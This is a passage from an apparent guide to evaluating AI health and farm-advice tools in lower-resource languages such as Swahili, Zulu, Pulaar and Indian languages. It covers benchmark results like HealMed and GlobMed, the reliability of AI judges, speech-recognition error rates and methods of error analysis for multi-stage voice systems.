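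Extra tokens raise costs and also slow responses, because a model generates tokens one at a time. They also reduce how much text a model can consider at once. By Somide's figures, a model with a 128,000-token limit can consider about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. A team that caps answers at 300 tokens to keep them short may unintentionally limit Amharic answers to about 33 words, compared with about 246 in English.

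Somide treats the last column of the table as the relative number of tokens needed to express the same meaning. That is accurate only if both languages use the same number of words, and Zulu often expresses several English words in one ("ngiyakuthanda" means "I love you"). If a Zulu translation of a 100-word English text had 70 words, it would need about 1.6 times as many tokens as the English, rather than 2.26 times. Zulu therefore probably needs fewer tokens than the table suggests.

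Comparisons of tokenizers on the same language don't have this problem. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, uses only about a third as many tokens for Amharic as GPT-5 does, so a team serving Ethiopia should check the tokenizer as well as the price per token.

It is less clear how much token splitting harms the answers. GPT-5's tokenizer splits Swahili and Wolof to almost the same degree. Yet in Yang and colleagues' tests, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, answered 43% of US medical exam questions correctly in Swahili and 16% in Wolof. The comparison is rough because MedGemma uses a different tokenizer, but it suggests that the amount of training text affects accuracy more than token splitting does.

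Terminology is a problem even for a model that performs well in the language. A Thai clinician who advised the HealMed team said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors use the English ones. Doctors could therefore find a model that translates every term into Thai harder to understand than one that mixes the two languages. The right mixture varies by language and type of term, and a nurse and a patient may need different words for the same illness.

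Dialect is another difficulty, because exam questions use standard written language. People in Nairobi often mix Swahili with English and Sheng, an urban slang, so a model that scores well in standard Swahili may not understand them.

### The same questions in nine languages

HealMed consists of 1,000 medical items in English and versions of them in German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Because every language has the same items, differences in topic or difficulty can't explain the gaps between languages.

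The items include 300 multiple-choice questions, most of them from medical exams, and 400 open questions, half of them sent by members of the public to the US National Library of Medicine. For the other 300 items, the model reads a medical passage and a statement, then judges whether the statement follows from the passage. In some cases, it can also answer that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell.

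Language models translated the items, then two medical experts who knew both languages reviewed each translation. The first expert rated its accuracy, fluency and completeness and corrected it. The second independently rated the original translation, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors. The work took two years and involved 23 experts.

The researchers then tested 14 models on the 600 items that don't require a written answer. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 of these models over the six datasets the items came from. The first five models are the commercial ones.

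| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4% | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.9% | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.6% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
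| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 65.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.0% | 45.3% | 25.7% |

Across all 14 models, the average loss compared with English was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. It was 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, and about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. The averages for Swahili and Zulu describe few of the models well, because the commercial models had small losses and most of the others had very large ones.

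The researchers also compared each model's average in the six higher-resource languages with its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the commercial models, 9.7 for Gemma 3 27B, 26.8 for Qwen2.5 72B, and 13.6 to 20.8 for the three models made specifically for medicine. Including Thai narrows these gaps, because models did about as well in it as in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 13 points lower in Zulu than in English.

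A drop of a few points in accuracy can mean a large increase in mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash answered about one in nine questions incorrectly in English and about one in five in Zulu.

English scores were a poor guide to which open model to use in South Africa. Qwen2.5 72B beat Gemma 3 27B by 6 points in English, but Gemma was almost twice as accurate in Zulu.

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect more than a lack of medical knowledge. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B correctly answered one of 75 questions from a Spanish medical exam when they were asked in Zulu, while random guessing among four or five options would average at least 15. The model must often have failed to return a valid letter, perhaps because the instructions were also in Zulu. This would still be a serious fault in a Zulu helpline, but a team might fix it by rewriting the instructions, which wouldn't make up for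 missing medical knowledge.

Each dataset contributed only 75 or 150 items per language, so small differences for one model could be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.4's drop of less than 2 points in Swahili neither clearly shows a gap nor rules one out.

### What goes wrong in written answers

HealMed's open questions are closer to a helpline's job. Ten models answered them, and GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for completeness, safety and three other qualities. The average score was 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English and 1.26 lower in Zulu. The judge also recorded specific problems:

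| Share of answers with | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| An overall score below 3 | 47.2% | 59.7% |
| Wrong or misleading medical terms | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Major problems with fluency | 39.6% | 52.7% |
| The wrong language, or a confusing mixture | 17.0% | 30.9% |
| A safety score of 1 or 2 | 16.6% | 22.5% |

In English, only 10.3% of answers scored below 3. Eight of the ten models were open, so the table mostly reflects how open models performed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash performed no worse overall in the lower-resource languages.

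However, these scores depend on an AI judge, and AI judges are often weak in these languages. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's judgments with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of Thai, Chinese and Japanese. Agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. They did not make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, where the results matter most.

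The judge may also have scored the Zulu answers too generously. Averaged over the three sets of open questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.74 in English and 3.98 in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 scored 4.10 and 4.23. But both models did worse in Zulu on the other 600 items. The judge probably misses mistakes in Zulu or applies a different standard, although the models may really write better medical advice in Zulu than in English. The same judge scored the open models, so their large drops are harder to dismiss.

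Models may also be less likely to decline questions when they are unsure in these languages. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) told models to decline medical questions when unsure, and measured how often they declined rather than giving a wrong answer. Phi-4 mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 91% on average in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, fell only from 91% to 84%. A team that relies on a small model to decline when unsure should test this in every language it serves.

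### Is the model weak, or is the translation bad?

A low score on a translated test can come from the model's weakness in the language or from errors in the translation. HealMed's instructions to reviewers give the example of "bachelor's degree" translated as "single man's degree". Even a model with perfect command of the language may get a question wrong if it contains a mistake like this. Bad translation can also raise a score, for example by leaving an English medical term in the Swahili text where the model can recognise it.

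HealMed ran all 14 models on both the machine-translated and corrected versions of the 600 items. It then subtracted the change in English scores, where the questions hadn't changed, from the change in the other languages' scores. The average size of the remaining difference was 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. Scores were sometimes higher on the corrected version and sometimes lower.

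Translation errors of this size can't explain Qwen2.5's 51-point drop in Zulu. But the commercial models dropped only about 4 points in Swahili and 9 in Zulu, so the choice of translation could affect their scores almost as much as the language does.

These differences may overstate how much the translations mattered. The experts changed less than 2% of the words in Swahili and Zulu. Each model answered each question once, in most cases at a setting that adds randomness, so some of the difference is due to chance. If a model were guessing on 75 questions, its score would typically change by about 6 points between two attempts. This noise remains in the average because the average counts the size of each change but not its direction, so random rises and falls don't cancel out. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference comes from the translation.

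On the open questions, answers scored slightly lower with the corrected translations in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suspect that the judge favours the literal wording of machine translation. If so, testing a tool only with machine translation could overstate how well it handles questions that people phrase naturally.

Even a carefully reviewed translation keeps the structure of the original question, and often its patient and hospital too, so it isn't equivalent to a question that a Swahili speaker wrote. Yang and colleagues found indirect evidence that the original language matters. On datasets originally written in English, models did significantly worse in most other languages, even widely used ones such as French. On datasets originally written in Spanish, the differences among widely used languages were much smaller. Part of English's apparent advantage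 may therefore come from using the original questions. This can't be the main reason models did worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, because those languages were far behind on both sets of data.

The Rwandan study avoided much of this problem because health workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda. It found only a small drop in performance in that language.

Questions that a language model writes in the local language need careful review too. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, a leading model wrote question-and-answer pairs from source texts, and an automated check removed bad ones. Human reviewers still discarded 20% to 25% of the remaining pairs.

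### When the scorer changes with the language

Yang and colleagues' main project, GlobMed, shows how changing the scorer can make a comparison between languages unreliable. Its dataset contains more than 800,000 medical items in 20 languages and supplied most of HealMed's machine translations. Yang and colleagues tested 56 models in 12 of the languages, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and nearly all did worse in the African languages.

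To see whether this was also true of written answers, they gave two models 30 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench in six languages. GPT-5.5 scored the English answers. In each of the other languages, two medical experts scored every answer without knowing which model had written it.

| Language | Scorer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 51.1% |
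| French | Experts | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Japanese | Experts | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| Korean | Experts | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| Swahili | Experts | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| Yoruba | Experts | 54.0% | 60.8% |

English scored lowest for both models, most likely because GPT-5.5 marked it more harshly than the experts marked the other five languages. Those five are also hard to compare with each other, because each had its own pair of experts, and one pair may have been stricter than another. Yang and colleagues conclude that differences between languages persist in open conversations, but the table can't show which languages the models are better at.

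A development organisation could easily make the same mistake by using an AI judge to score English answers and nurses to score Swahili ones. A better method is to have clinicians who speak both languages score answers in both, in mixed order.

### Indian and African languages outside medicine

Stronger models show smaller gaps in other fields too. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026) reports ten models' scores on MILU 1.5, a knowledge test. All ten did better in English than in Indian languages on average, but the gap was considerably smaller for the strongest.

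The gap also depends on the task. The strongest models' mathematics scores varied by no more than about 3 points across 12 Indian languages, while the leading models' scores for following precise instructions varied by 8.5 to 11.6 points. A good result in one skill therefore doesn't show that a tool will follow detailed rules in Tamil, such as never naming a dose without a warning.

The table below shows gaps between scores in English and average scores across several Indian languages. The tests differ, so it is best to compare models within the same test. In the database test, *IndicDBBench* (2026), models turn ordinary questions into database queries. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) covers science and mathematics questions with pictures.

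| Test | Model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.1 |
| Database queries | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5 |
| Database queries | Sarvam 105B | 7.0 |
| Database queries | Gemma 3 27B | 18.6 |
| Questions with pictures | Gemma 3 27B | 9.8 |
| Questions with pictures | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 20.4 to 21.9 |

Averages over "Indian languages" hide differences between language families too. In the picture test, all eight models' performance dropped more in Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Kannada, than in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi. The difference was negligible for Gemma but 13 points for Aya Vision 8B, whose target languages include Hindi but no Dravidian ones.

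Users also hint at things rather than stating them. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Models always scored higher when choosing the right interpretation from a list than when judging whether a statement followed from the text. The odds of guessing correctly differ between the two formats, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a multiple-choice test could overstate how well an AI helpline will understand a woman who only hints at domestic violence.

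The evidence on African languages is older. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used a benchmark of seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model tested did better in English. But Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English on the easy task of identifying a text's topic.

### Is the gap closing?

For leading commercial models, the gap seems to be closing in the larger languages. In HealMed, all five of these models scored above 82% in Swahili. Models also no longer always do best in English. In IndicQuest v2, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English, whereas every model did best in English in the first version of that benchmark. The newest model in HealMed came out in June 2026, and later ones may have smaller gaps.

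A project that can send its messages to a commercial supplier can often avoid the worst language gaps without buying the most expensive model. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper, faster line of models, lost fewer points in Zulu than the larger Claude Opus 4.8. On database queries, GPT-5.4 Mini had about the same gap as GPT-5.6 Luna.

The problem is greater for projects that can't do this, either because their tools have to work on a phone without a connection or because governments don't want health data to leave the country. These projects need open models, often small ones. HealMed's comparison is a little unfair to open models, because most of those it tested are older than the commercial ones. But age doesn't fully explain the gap. OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B came out in the same month, yet o4-mini scored 10 points lower in Zulu than in English, while Qwen3 32B, with reasoning,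 scored 51 points lower.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7% across 12 languages, close to the best commercial model's 77.3%. The smaller gpt-oss-20B averaged 67.4%, more than the larger MedGemma 27B. These averages include eight higher-resource languages, so a team would still need to check the scores for its own language.

Teams can also train a small model further. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on GlobMed, with these results on US medical exam questions:

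| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.7% | 66.8% |
| Swahili | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| Yoruba | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Zulu | 10.4% | 45.4% |
| Wolof | 8.8% | 47.0% |

The gains are large, but part of them probably comes from learning to return a valid option. Before training, the model did worse than random guessing among four options in all four African languages. Afterwards, it still got more than half of the African-language questions wrong and had lost 5 points in English.

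Further training on general text can also help, but not in every language. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for translating from English into 24 African languages from 18 to 37 out of 100. The score for Zulu rose from 12 to 50, while Wolof's stayed at 9.

A model that its developers describe as African, Indian or medical isn't necessarily the better choice. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models with extra training on African languages were worse at teaching those languages to English speakers than the models they were built from. In IndicQuest v2, Gemma 4 31B beat the Indian model Sarvam 30B by 17 to 28 points in Indian languages. The judge, another Gemma model, may have favoured its own family, but that is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

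Studies disagree on whether medical models do better than general models in lower-resource languages. In HealMed, MedGemma 27B did better than the general model Gemma 3 27B in English but 9 points worse in Zulu. Yang and colleagues found that MedGemma did better in all 12 languages they tested, including Zulu. Their result is probably more reliable, because they used 16 times as many questions and ran each test five times. They also found that several other medical models did worse than the general models they were built on, some by more than 20 points.

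The choice of model can matter more than the language of the prompt. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses for Maternal Health Queries*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots pregnancy questions in English and in Telugu, and told them to answer in Telugu both times. Ten gynaecologists rated the answers. Gemini averaged 10 out of 10 for accuracy with English prompts and 9.5 with Telugu ones, while ChatGPT averaged 7 and 8. The study doesn't report how many questions it used, so its exact scores deserve little weight. An automated measure of similarity to a doctor's answers ranked Perplexity first instead of Gemini, which is another reason to have speakers of the language read the answers.

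Neither HealMed nor GlobMed includes Pulaar, the language of the farm adviser in Senegal. Good results in Swahili are weak evidence of how well a model will perform in Pulaar, because Swahili has far more digital text. Results in Wolof, another Senegalese language, are probably a better guide, and Yang and colleagues found Wolof hard for every model they tested.

To measure the gap for its own tool, a team could collect 100 questions from Pulaar speakers, have someone who knows both languages and farming translate them into English, and run both versions through the tool. Starting with Pulaar questions keeps the Pulaar wording natural. A bilingual agronomist can score both sets of answers in mixed order. If the tool gets 85 questions right in English and 60 in Pulaar, farmers are getting much worse advice than the English score suggests. If it gets 60 right in both, the language isn't the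 main problem, and the team should first check whether the tool has the right information about farming in Senegal.

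## How is the failing part of a system found and fixed?

An AI farm adviser that gets 85 questions right in English and 60 in Pulaar has a language problem, but the scores don't show which part of the system is failing. It might transcribe farmers' speech incorrectly, mistranslate it, search for the wrong thing or write bad Pulaar, and each fault needs a different repair. Somebody has to read the failed conversations to find the fault. Developers call this error analysis, and the Center for Global Development pairs it with scoring in the fourth of its six steps.

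### Read, name, group and count

*AI Evals* treats error analysis as the most important part of evaluation. Its routine goes roughly like this:

1. Collect about 100 varied conversations, including what the system did behind the scenes in each.
2. Have a domain expert read at least 30 and write a free-form note on anything that went wrong.
3. In each failed conversation, note the first thing that went wrong, since one early mistake can cause several later ones.
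4. Group similar notes under named causes, and count them.
5. Keep reading until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure.
6. Fix one cause and rerun the test.

A language model can help with the grouping and can search for more examples of a known failure. But the guide recommends that the expert read the first 30 alone, because the model's suggestions could bias what the expert notices.

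*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) gives the example of Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for apartment leasing. Awkward conversations, failures to pass people to a human, and trouble with rescheduling made up over 60% of the assistant's problems. It mishandled about two-thirds of requests with dates like "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for those requests and improved the assistant until its success rate on them rose from 33% to 95%. Husain worked with the company and doesn't say how many conversations these percentages come from, so other teams may not see gains that large.

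The most common cause isn't always the one to fix first. A pregnancy helpline should fix two missed emergencies before a dozen cold replies.

*AI Evals* also recommends noting problems that have nothing to do with the model. On a helpline, the handover to a nurse might be one. Even if the AI recognises an emergency correctly, the helpline can still fail the woman if the nurse takes an hour to reply or has to ask for her symptoms again. The record should therefore continue until someone has dealt with her problem.

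### What to record at each stage

A trace is the complete record of one conversation, from the user's first message to the final response. The table shows what a trace might contain for the Hindi "mushroom" question from Collis and colleagues, described earlier.

| Stage | What the system records | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The audio and the transcript | The farmer said "mushraum", but the transcript has "machchharon" |
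| Translation into English | The text before and after | "Mosquitoes", a correct translation of the wrong word |
| Retrieval | The search query and the passages found, in order | Passages that have nothing to do with mushrooms |
| Writing the answer | The instructions, the model's version and its draft | A sensible answer to a question nobody asked |
| Translation and speech output | The final text and audio | Nothing new |

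The system should also record how long each stage took. Collis and colleagues list the cause of slow replies as an open question for all five of their farm advisers.

Someone who saw only the search results might spend a week improving the search when the fault was in the transcript. To confirm that the transcript is at fault, the team can correct it by hand and rerun the remaining stages. If the answer is now about mushrooms, speech recognition was the problem. If the answer is still wrong, a later stage also has a fault. This check also keeps the team from blaming a harmless error, such as a misspelling that didn't affect the language model's answer.

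Users can say that an answer was bad, but they are less reliable at identifying which component caused it. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, tested KasaHealth, a voice app that answers young Ghanaians' questions about sexual health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health conversations they rated in the app, and the 50 testers rated translation the best component. But when testers reviewed individual translations, they flagged 29 exchanges, 18 of them for bad translation. For Ewe, they gave 16 thumbs-down and one thumbs-up.

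### Word error rate, and the words that matter

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate, which compares the system's transcript with one written by a person:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the person's transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

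Suppose a health worker says, "The child weighs fourteen kilos and has had fever for three days." One recogniser writes "forty" instead of "fourteen", which is one error in 12 words, or 8%. Another writes, "Child weighs fourteen kilos had fever three days," which leaves out four words, for an error rate of 33%. Yet the second transcript contains everything needed to choose a dose, while the first would make a system that calculates doses by weight nearly triple the dose.

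Negation is just as easy to lose. In Swahili, "anatoka damu" (a woman is bleeding) and "hatoki damu" (she isn't bleeding) differ by only one word.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate reflects this kind of danger. Two clinicians compared 298 pairs of correct and faulty transcripts of patients' speech in English and judged whether each mistake would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate correlated poorly with their judgments, and so did measures designed to compare meaning. An AI judge tuned on most of the pairs did much better, agreeing with the clinicians 90% of the time, but the researchers held back only 50 pairs for testing.

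A simpler fix is to count errors only in the words that matter. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A list like that would miss both "forty" and a lost "not", so a team would need to add numbers and negations. *Beyond WER* (2026) measures negation separately, as the share of conversations in which the transcript reverses at least one clinical fact, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". A farm adviser's list could include the words farmers use for crops, pests, chemicals and quantities.

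For languages that build long words out of many parts, Microsoft also reports character error rate, which counts wrong letters. Word error rate counts a whole word as wrong if one letter is wrong, even if any reader could still understand it.

Error rates vary enormously between recognisers. *BuzzASR* (2026) compares several, including OpenAI's Whisper and two from Meta, MMS and Omnilingual:

| Recogniser | Spanish | Swahili | Luganda | Luo |
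|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.6% | 58.0% | 116.8% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 115.0% | 99.0% |
| MMS | 8.7% | 20.7% | 33.6% | 38.3% |
| Omnilingual, large version | 6.2% | 17.0% | 30.9% | 32.0% |

Whisper is the best of the four in Spanish and close to useless in Luganda. A team that picked it for its results in a major language could spend months adjusting instructions and documents when the fault was in the first stage.

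### How much accuracy does speaking cost?

Word error rate doesn't show how many answers a bad transcript spoils. Adila, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-HELM Audio*, measured this directly by giving language models the same questions in two forms. In one, the model got the original text. In the other, a speech synthesiser read the text aloud, a recogniser transcribed it, and the model answered the transcript. The scoring was identical. These are the results for a commercial combination, ElevenLabs' recogniser with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

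| Task | Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Chinese | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| Multiple choice | English | 92.3% | 76.8% |
| Following instructions | English | 97.1% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions | Malay | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Following instructions | Indonesian | 89.5% | 58.1% |
| Following instructions | Tamil | 81.9% | 41.9% |

A combination of open models also lost 40 points in Tamil. Adila and colleagues think multiple choice suffers less because a model can often infer a wrongly transcribed noun from context. But if the recogniser drops "three" from an instruction to use exactly three sentences, the model can't infer the missing number and follows a different instruction.

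They conclude that organisations should invest in better speech recognition rather than larger language models. For Tamil that is probably right, but their design can't separate the recogniser's mistakes from the synthesiser's, so any Tamil the synthetic voice mispronounced could count as a recognition error. The 21-point loss in English is also hard to explain by weak recognition alone, and some of these written instructions may not work when read aloud. But a synthetic voice is probably clearer than a farmer calling from a field, so losses in real use could be larger. A team can avoid both problems by recording its own users, having someone type out what they said, and running both the recordings and the typed versions through the system.

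### Voice systems in Swahili, Kikuyu, Kinyarwanda and other languages

The broadest public comparison of complete voice systems for these languages comes from Gooey.AI, a company that lets developers connect AI models into chains. Its *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, which the Gates Foundation supports, cover 85 chains and 10 languages. Native speakers recorded questions about health, farming and education, and experts wrote ideal answers in English. GPT-5.1 scored each system's answer from 0 to 1 for how closely its meaning matched the expert's answer. Delay is the time from the spoken question to the spoken answer.

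In December 2025, Gooey.AI reported 85% to 96% accuracy in Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda, with delays of 4 to 10 seconds. The best systems combined a speech recogniser trained on the local language with a general language model. For Swahili, Jacaranda Health's recogniser gave the most accurate answers with Gemini 3 Pro, and a balance of accuracy and speed with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1. OpenAI's realtime models, which take in speech and produce speech without separate stages, did poorly on both accuracy and speed.

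The headline overstates the results for Kikuyu. In Gooey.AI's own *Kikuyu Audio to Text Benchmark* (2025), the best chain averaged 0.78 on only 26 questions. These figures are average similarity scores rather than shares of correct answers, so 0.78 could mean that every answer was slightly off or that a fifth of the answers were worthless.

The table combines the Kinyarwanda result with results from a later version of the evaluations, which includes newer models.

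| Language | Chain | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | MBaza recogniser, GPT-OSS | 0.88 | 4 seconds |
| Hausa | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | 16 seconds |
| Pashto | Omnilingual, GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 14 seconds |
| Igbo | Intron recogniser, Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 23 seconds |
| Igbo | Omnilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.51 | 15 seconds |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | Omnilingual, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.59 | 16 seconds |
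| Nigerian Fulfulde | Omnilingual, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.23 | 15 seconds |

Fulfulde is relevant because it is closely related to Pulaar. The two Fulfulde chains use the same recogniser, so the difference between 0.59 and 0.23 must come mostly from the language model. Even the better Fulfulde chain performs much worse than the Kinyarwanda one.

Scores from different versions of the page aren't comparable. An Igbo chain scored about 0.70 in the earlier version, while the best Igbo chain in the later version scores 0.55. Newer models are unlikely to have lowered Igbo scores that much, so the questions, the settings or the scoring have probably changed.

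A delay of 15 seconds is tolerable for a WhatsApp voice message but not for a phone call, where the caller hears silence. The five advisers that Collis and colleagues describe all had trouble staying consistently under 5 seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under 10 seconds, mainly by using servers in the same country and sending smaller audio files. The effect of server location and file size is a good reason to measure delay on a real phone in a village. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) notes that the time a test takes to run isn't the delay a user experiences.

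### Translate into English first, or answer directly?

Most of the farm-advice tools translated each question into English, answered it in English and translated the answer back. Models handled English best, and most of the good farming documents were in English.

Components that pass their own tests can still fail together, as the work on Kikuyu (spelled "Gikuyu" by Collis and colleagues) shows. The partners behind FarmerChat recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 hours of it, and trained what was then the best Kikuyu speech recogniser available. But when they passed its transcripts to a translation model, the results were much worse. A likely reason is that Kikuyu spelling isn't standardised, so the recogniser and the translation model may have expected different marks over "i" and "u". Kikuyu readers can cope with either spelling, but the translation changed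 substantially depending on the marks. Converting all text to one spelling between the two stages might fix much of the problem with little effort.

Everyday speech adds to the problem. O'Brian (2026) argues in *Sauti Halisi* that chaining speech recognition and translation amplifies errors in colloquial Swahili and in Swahili mixed with English. O'Brian is training a model to translate speech directly into English text. According to The Agency Fund, Jacaranda Health found in early tests that mixed language and dialect made Swahili speech recognition less accurate, and it planned to fine-tune Whisper on speech like its users'.

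Gooey.AI reports that models needed the translation steps for these languages as late as the third quarter of 2025, but that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and later models can often understand written Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda without them. Removing the steps saves little time. *Building AI for Underrepresented Languages and Creators* reports an average delay in Swahili of 6.3 seconds with translation, 6.0 without it, and 6.5 for a single model that handles speech directly. In the Kikuyu test, the best chain did not translate, but it did only slightly better than one that did, and the two also used different recognisers and language models.

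Answering directly is probably the better default now for Swahili, and a team that built a translating system in 2024 should test whether it still needs to translate. For a language like Pulaar, it is less clear which route is better. Translation also makes error analysis easier, because staff who don't speak Pulaar can read the English version in the trace. To compare the two routes fairly, a team should run the same recordings through both, with the same recogniser and language model, and have Pulaar speakers judge the answers.

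### The passage was missing, or the model misused it

Retrieval can fail in two ways that look alike to the farmer. Either the search doesn't find the right passage, or it does and the model ignores or misreads it. *AI Evals* recommends testing the search first. The team needs a set of questions, each matched to the passages that answer it, and can then calculate

recall at 5 = relevant passages among the first five results ÷ all relevant passages in the collection

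If two passages in the ministry's manual answer a question and only one is in the first five results, recall at 5 is 50%. The guide suggests having a language model write questions from the documents, so that the right passage is known in advance. This is quick, but the questions tend to repeat the documents' wording, which makes the search perform better in testing than it will when farmers use their own words for a pest.

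The team can test the second stage by attaching the right passages by hand, as in the earlier test for gaps in local knowledge. If the answers are still wrong, a better search won't fix them. The Zanzibar midwives' tool may have had this problem.

A faithfulness score can't replace these tests. freeCodeCamp describes a system that passed every test its team ran, yet gave wrong answers because the text it retrieved and faithfully repeated was incomplete. Suppose one page of a manual gives the dose of a pesticide and the next says not to spray in the two weeks before harvest. If the search finds only the first page, the adviser can repeat the dose accurately and get a perfect faithfulness score, while the farmer sprays a crop the family will eat five days later.

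The documents can also be wrong. If the manual still recommends a pesticide that the government has since banned, the advice will be illegal even if the search and the model both work perfectly. Most of the AIEP teams used dozens of sources, some more than 100, and found that checking them was slow, manual and never finished. Collis and colleagues still favour retrieval, partly because it leaves a "paper trail" that lets someone find the page behind a bad answer.

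### Four good stages can make a mediocre system

Suppose a voice adviser has four stages, every stage has to succeed for the answer to be right, and failures at one stage have nothing to do with failures at another. The chance of a right answer is then the product of the four success rates:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.69

| Stage | Success rate | First failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
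| Speech recognition | 90% | 10 |
| Translation | 95% | 4.5 |
| Retrieval | 85% | 12.8 |
| Writing the answer | 95% | 3.6 |

Each stage works most of the time, but farmers still get a wrong answer to almost one question in three. The last column shows the first failures a team would expect to count at each stage, and so which stage to fix first. Raising retrieval from 85% to 95% would raise the share of correct answers to 77%, about the same gain as perfect speech recognition would bring.

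Real stages aren't independent, so 69% is only a rough guide. A muffled question in a strong dialect is likely to cause errors at several stages. When stages fail on the same questions, the system gets fewer questions wrong overall. It would be right 85% of the time if every failure at the other three stages occurred on a question where retrieval also failed, and 65% of the time if no two stages failed on the same question.

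Those limits hold only if the team measured each stage inside the running system, and often it hasn't. A translation model that is 95% accurate on clean text may do much worse on a recogniser's transcripts, as in the Kikuyu case, and then the system can fall below 65%. Sometimes the system does better than those limits, because a good language model can work out from context that a farmer with a damp shed and a bag of spores is asking about mushrooms. So a team has to test the whole chain to learn how good it is, and use the results for each stage only to decide what to fix.

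### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | The model can do the task, but nobody told it what the team wanted | Can break something else |
| Better documents or search | The right passage is missing, outdated or hard to find | Checking documents never ends |
| Another model | A component fails often, and a rival does better on the same inputs | New faults, and possibly higher costs or longer delays |
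| Fine-tuning | The fault persists, and the team can get enough good examples | Collecting and checking the examples |
| Narrower scope | No affordable repair makes the tool safe | Some users lose the service |

The model's instructions are the first thing to check because changing them takes minutes. *AI Evals* observes that many teams find their model isn't meeting preferences they never wrote down, such as keeping answers short.

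The same guide advises against switching models unless error analysis suggests that the model is the problem. That is sensible for an English-language product built on a leading model, but in lower-resource languages, error analysis will point to the model more often. Replacing Whisper with the large version of Omnilingual cut the Swahili error rate in *BuzzASR* from 58% to 17%, and changing the language model more than doubled the Fulfulde score. Rewriting the instructions is unlikely to achieve gains that large. The replacement can also be a smaller model. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found that smaller recognisers fine-tuned on African English were competitive in accuracy and had shorter delays.

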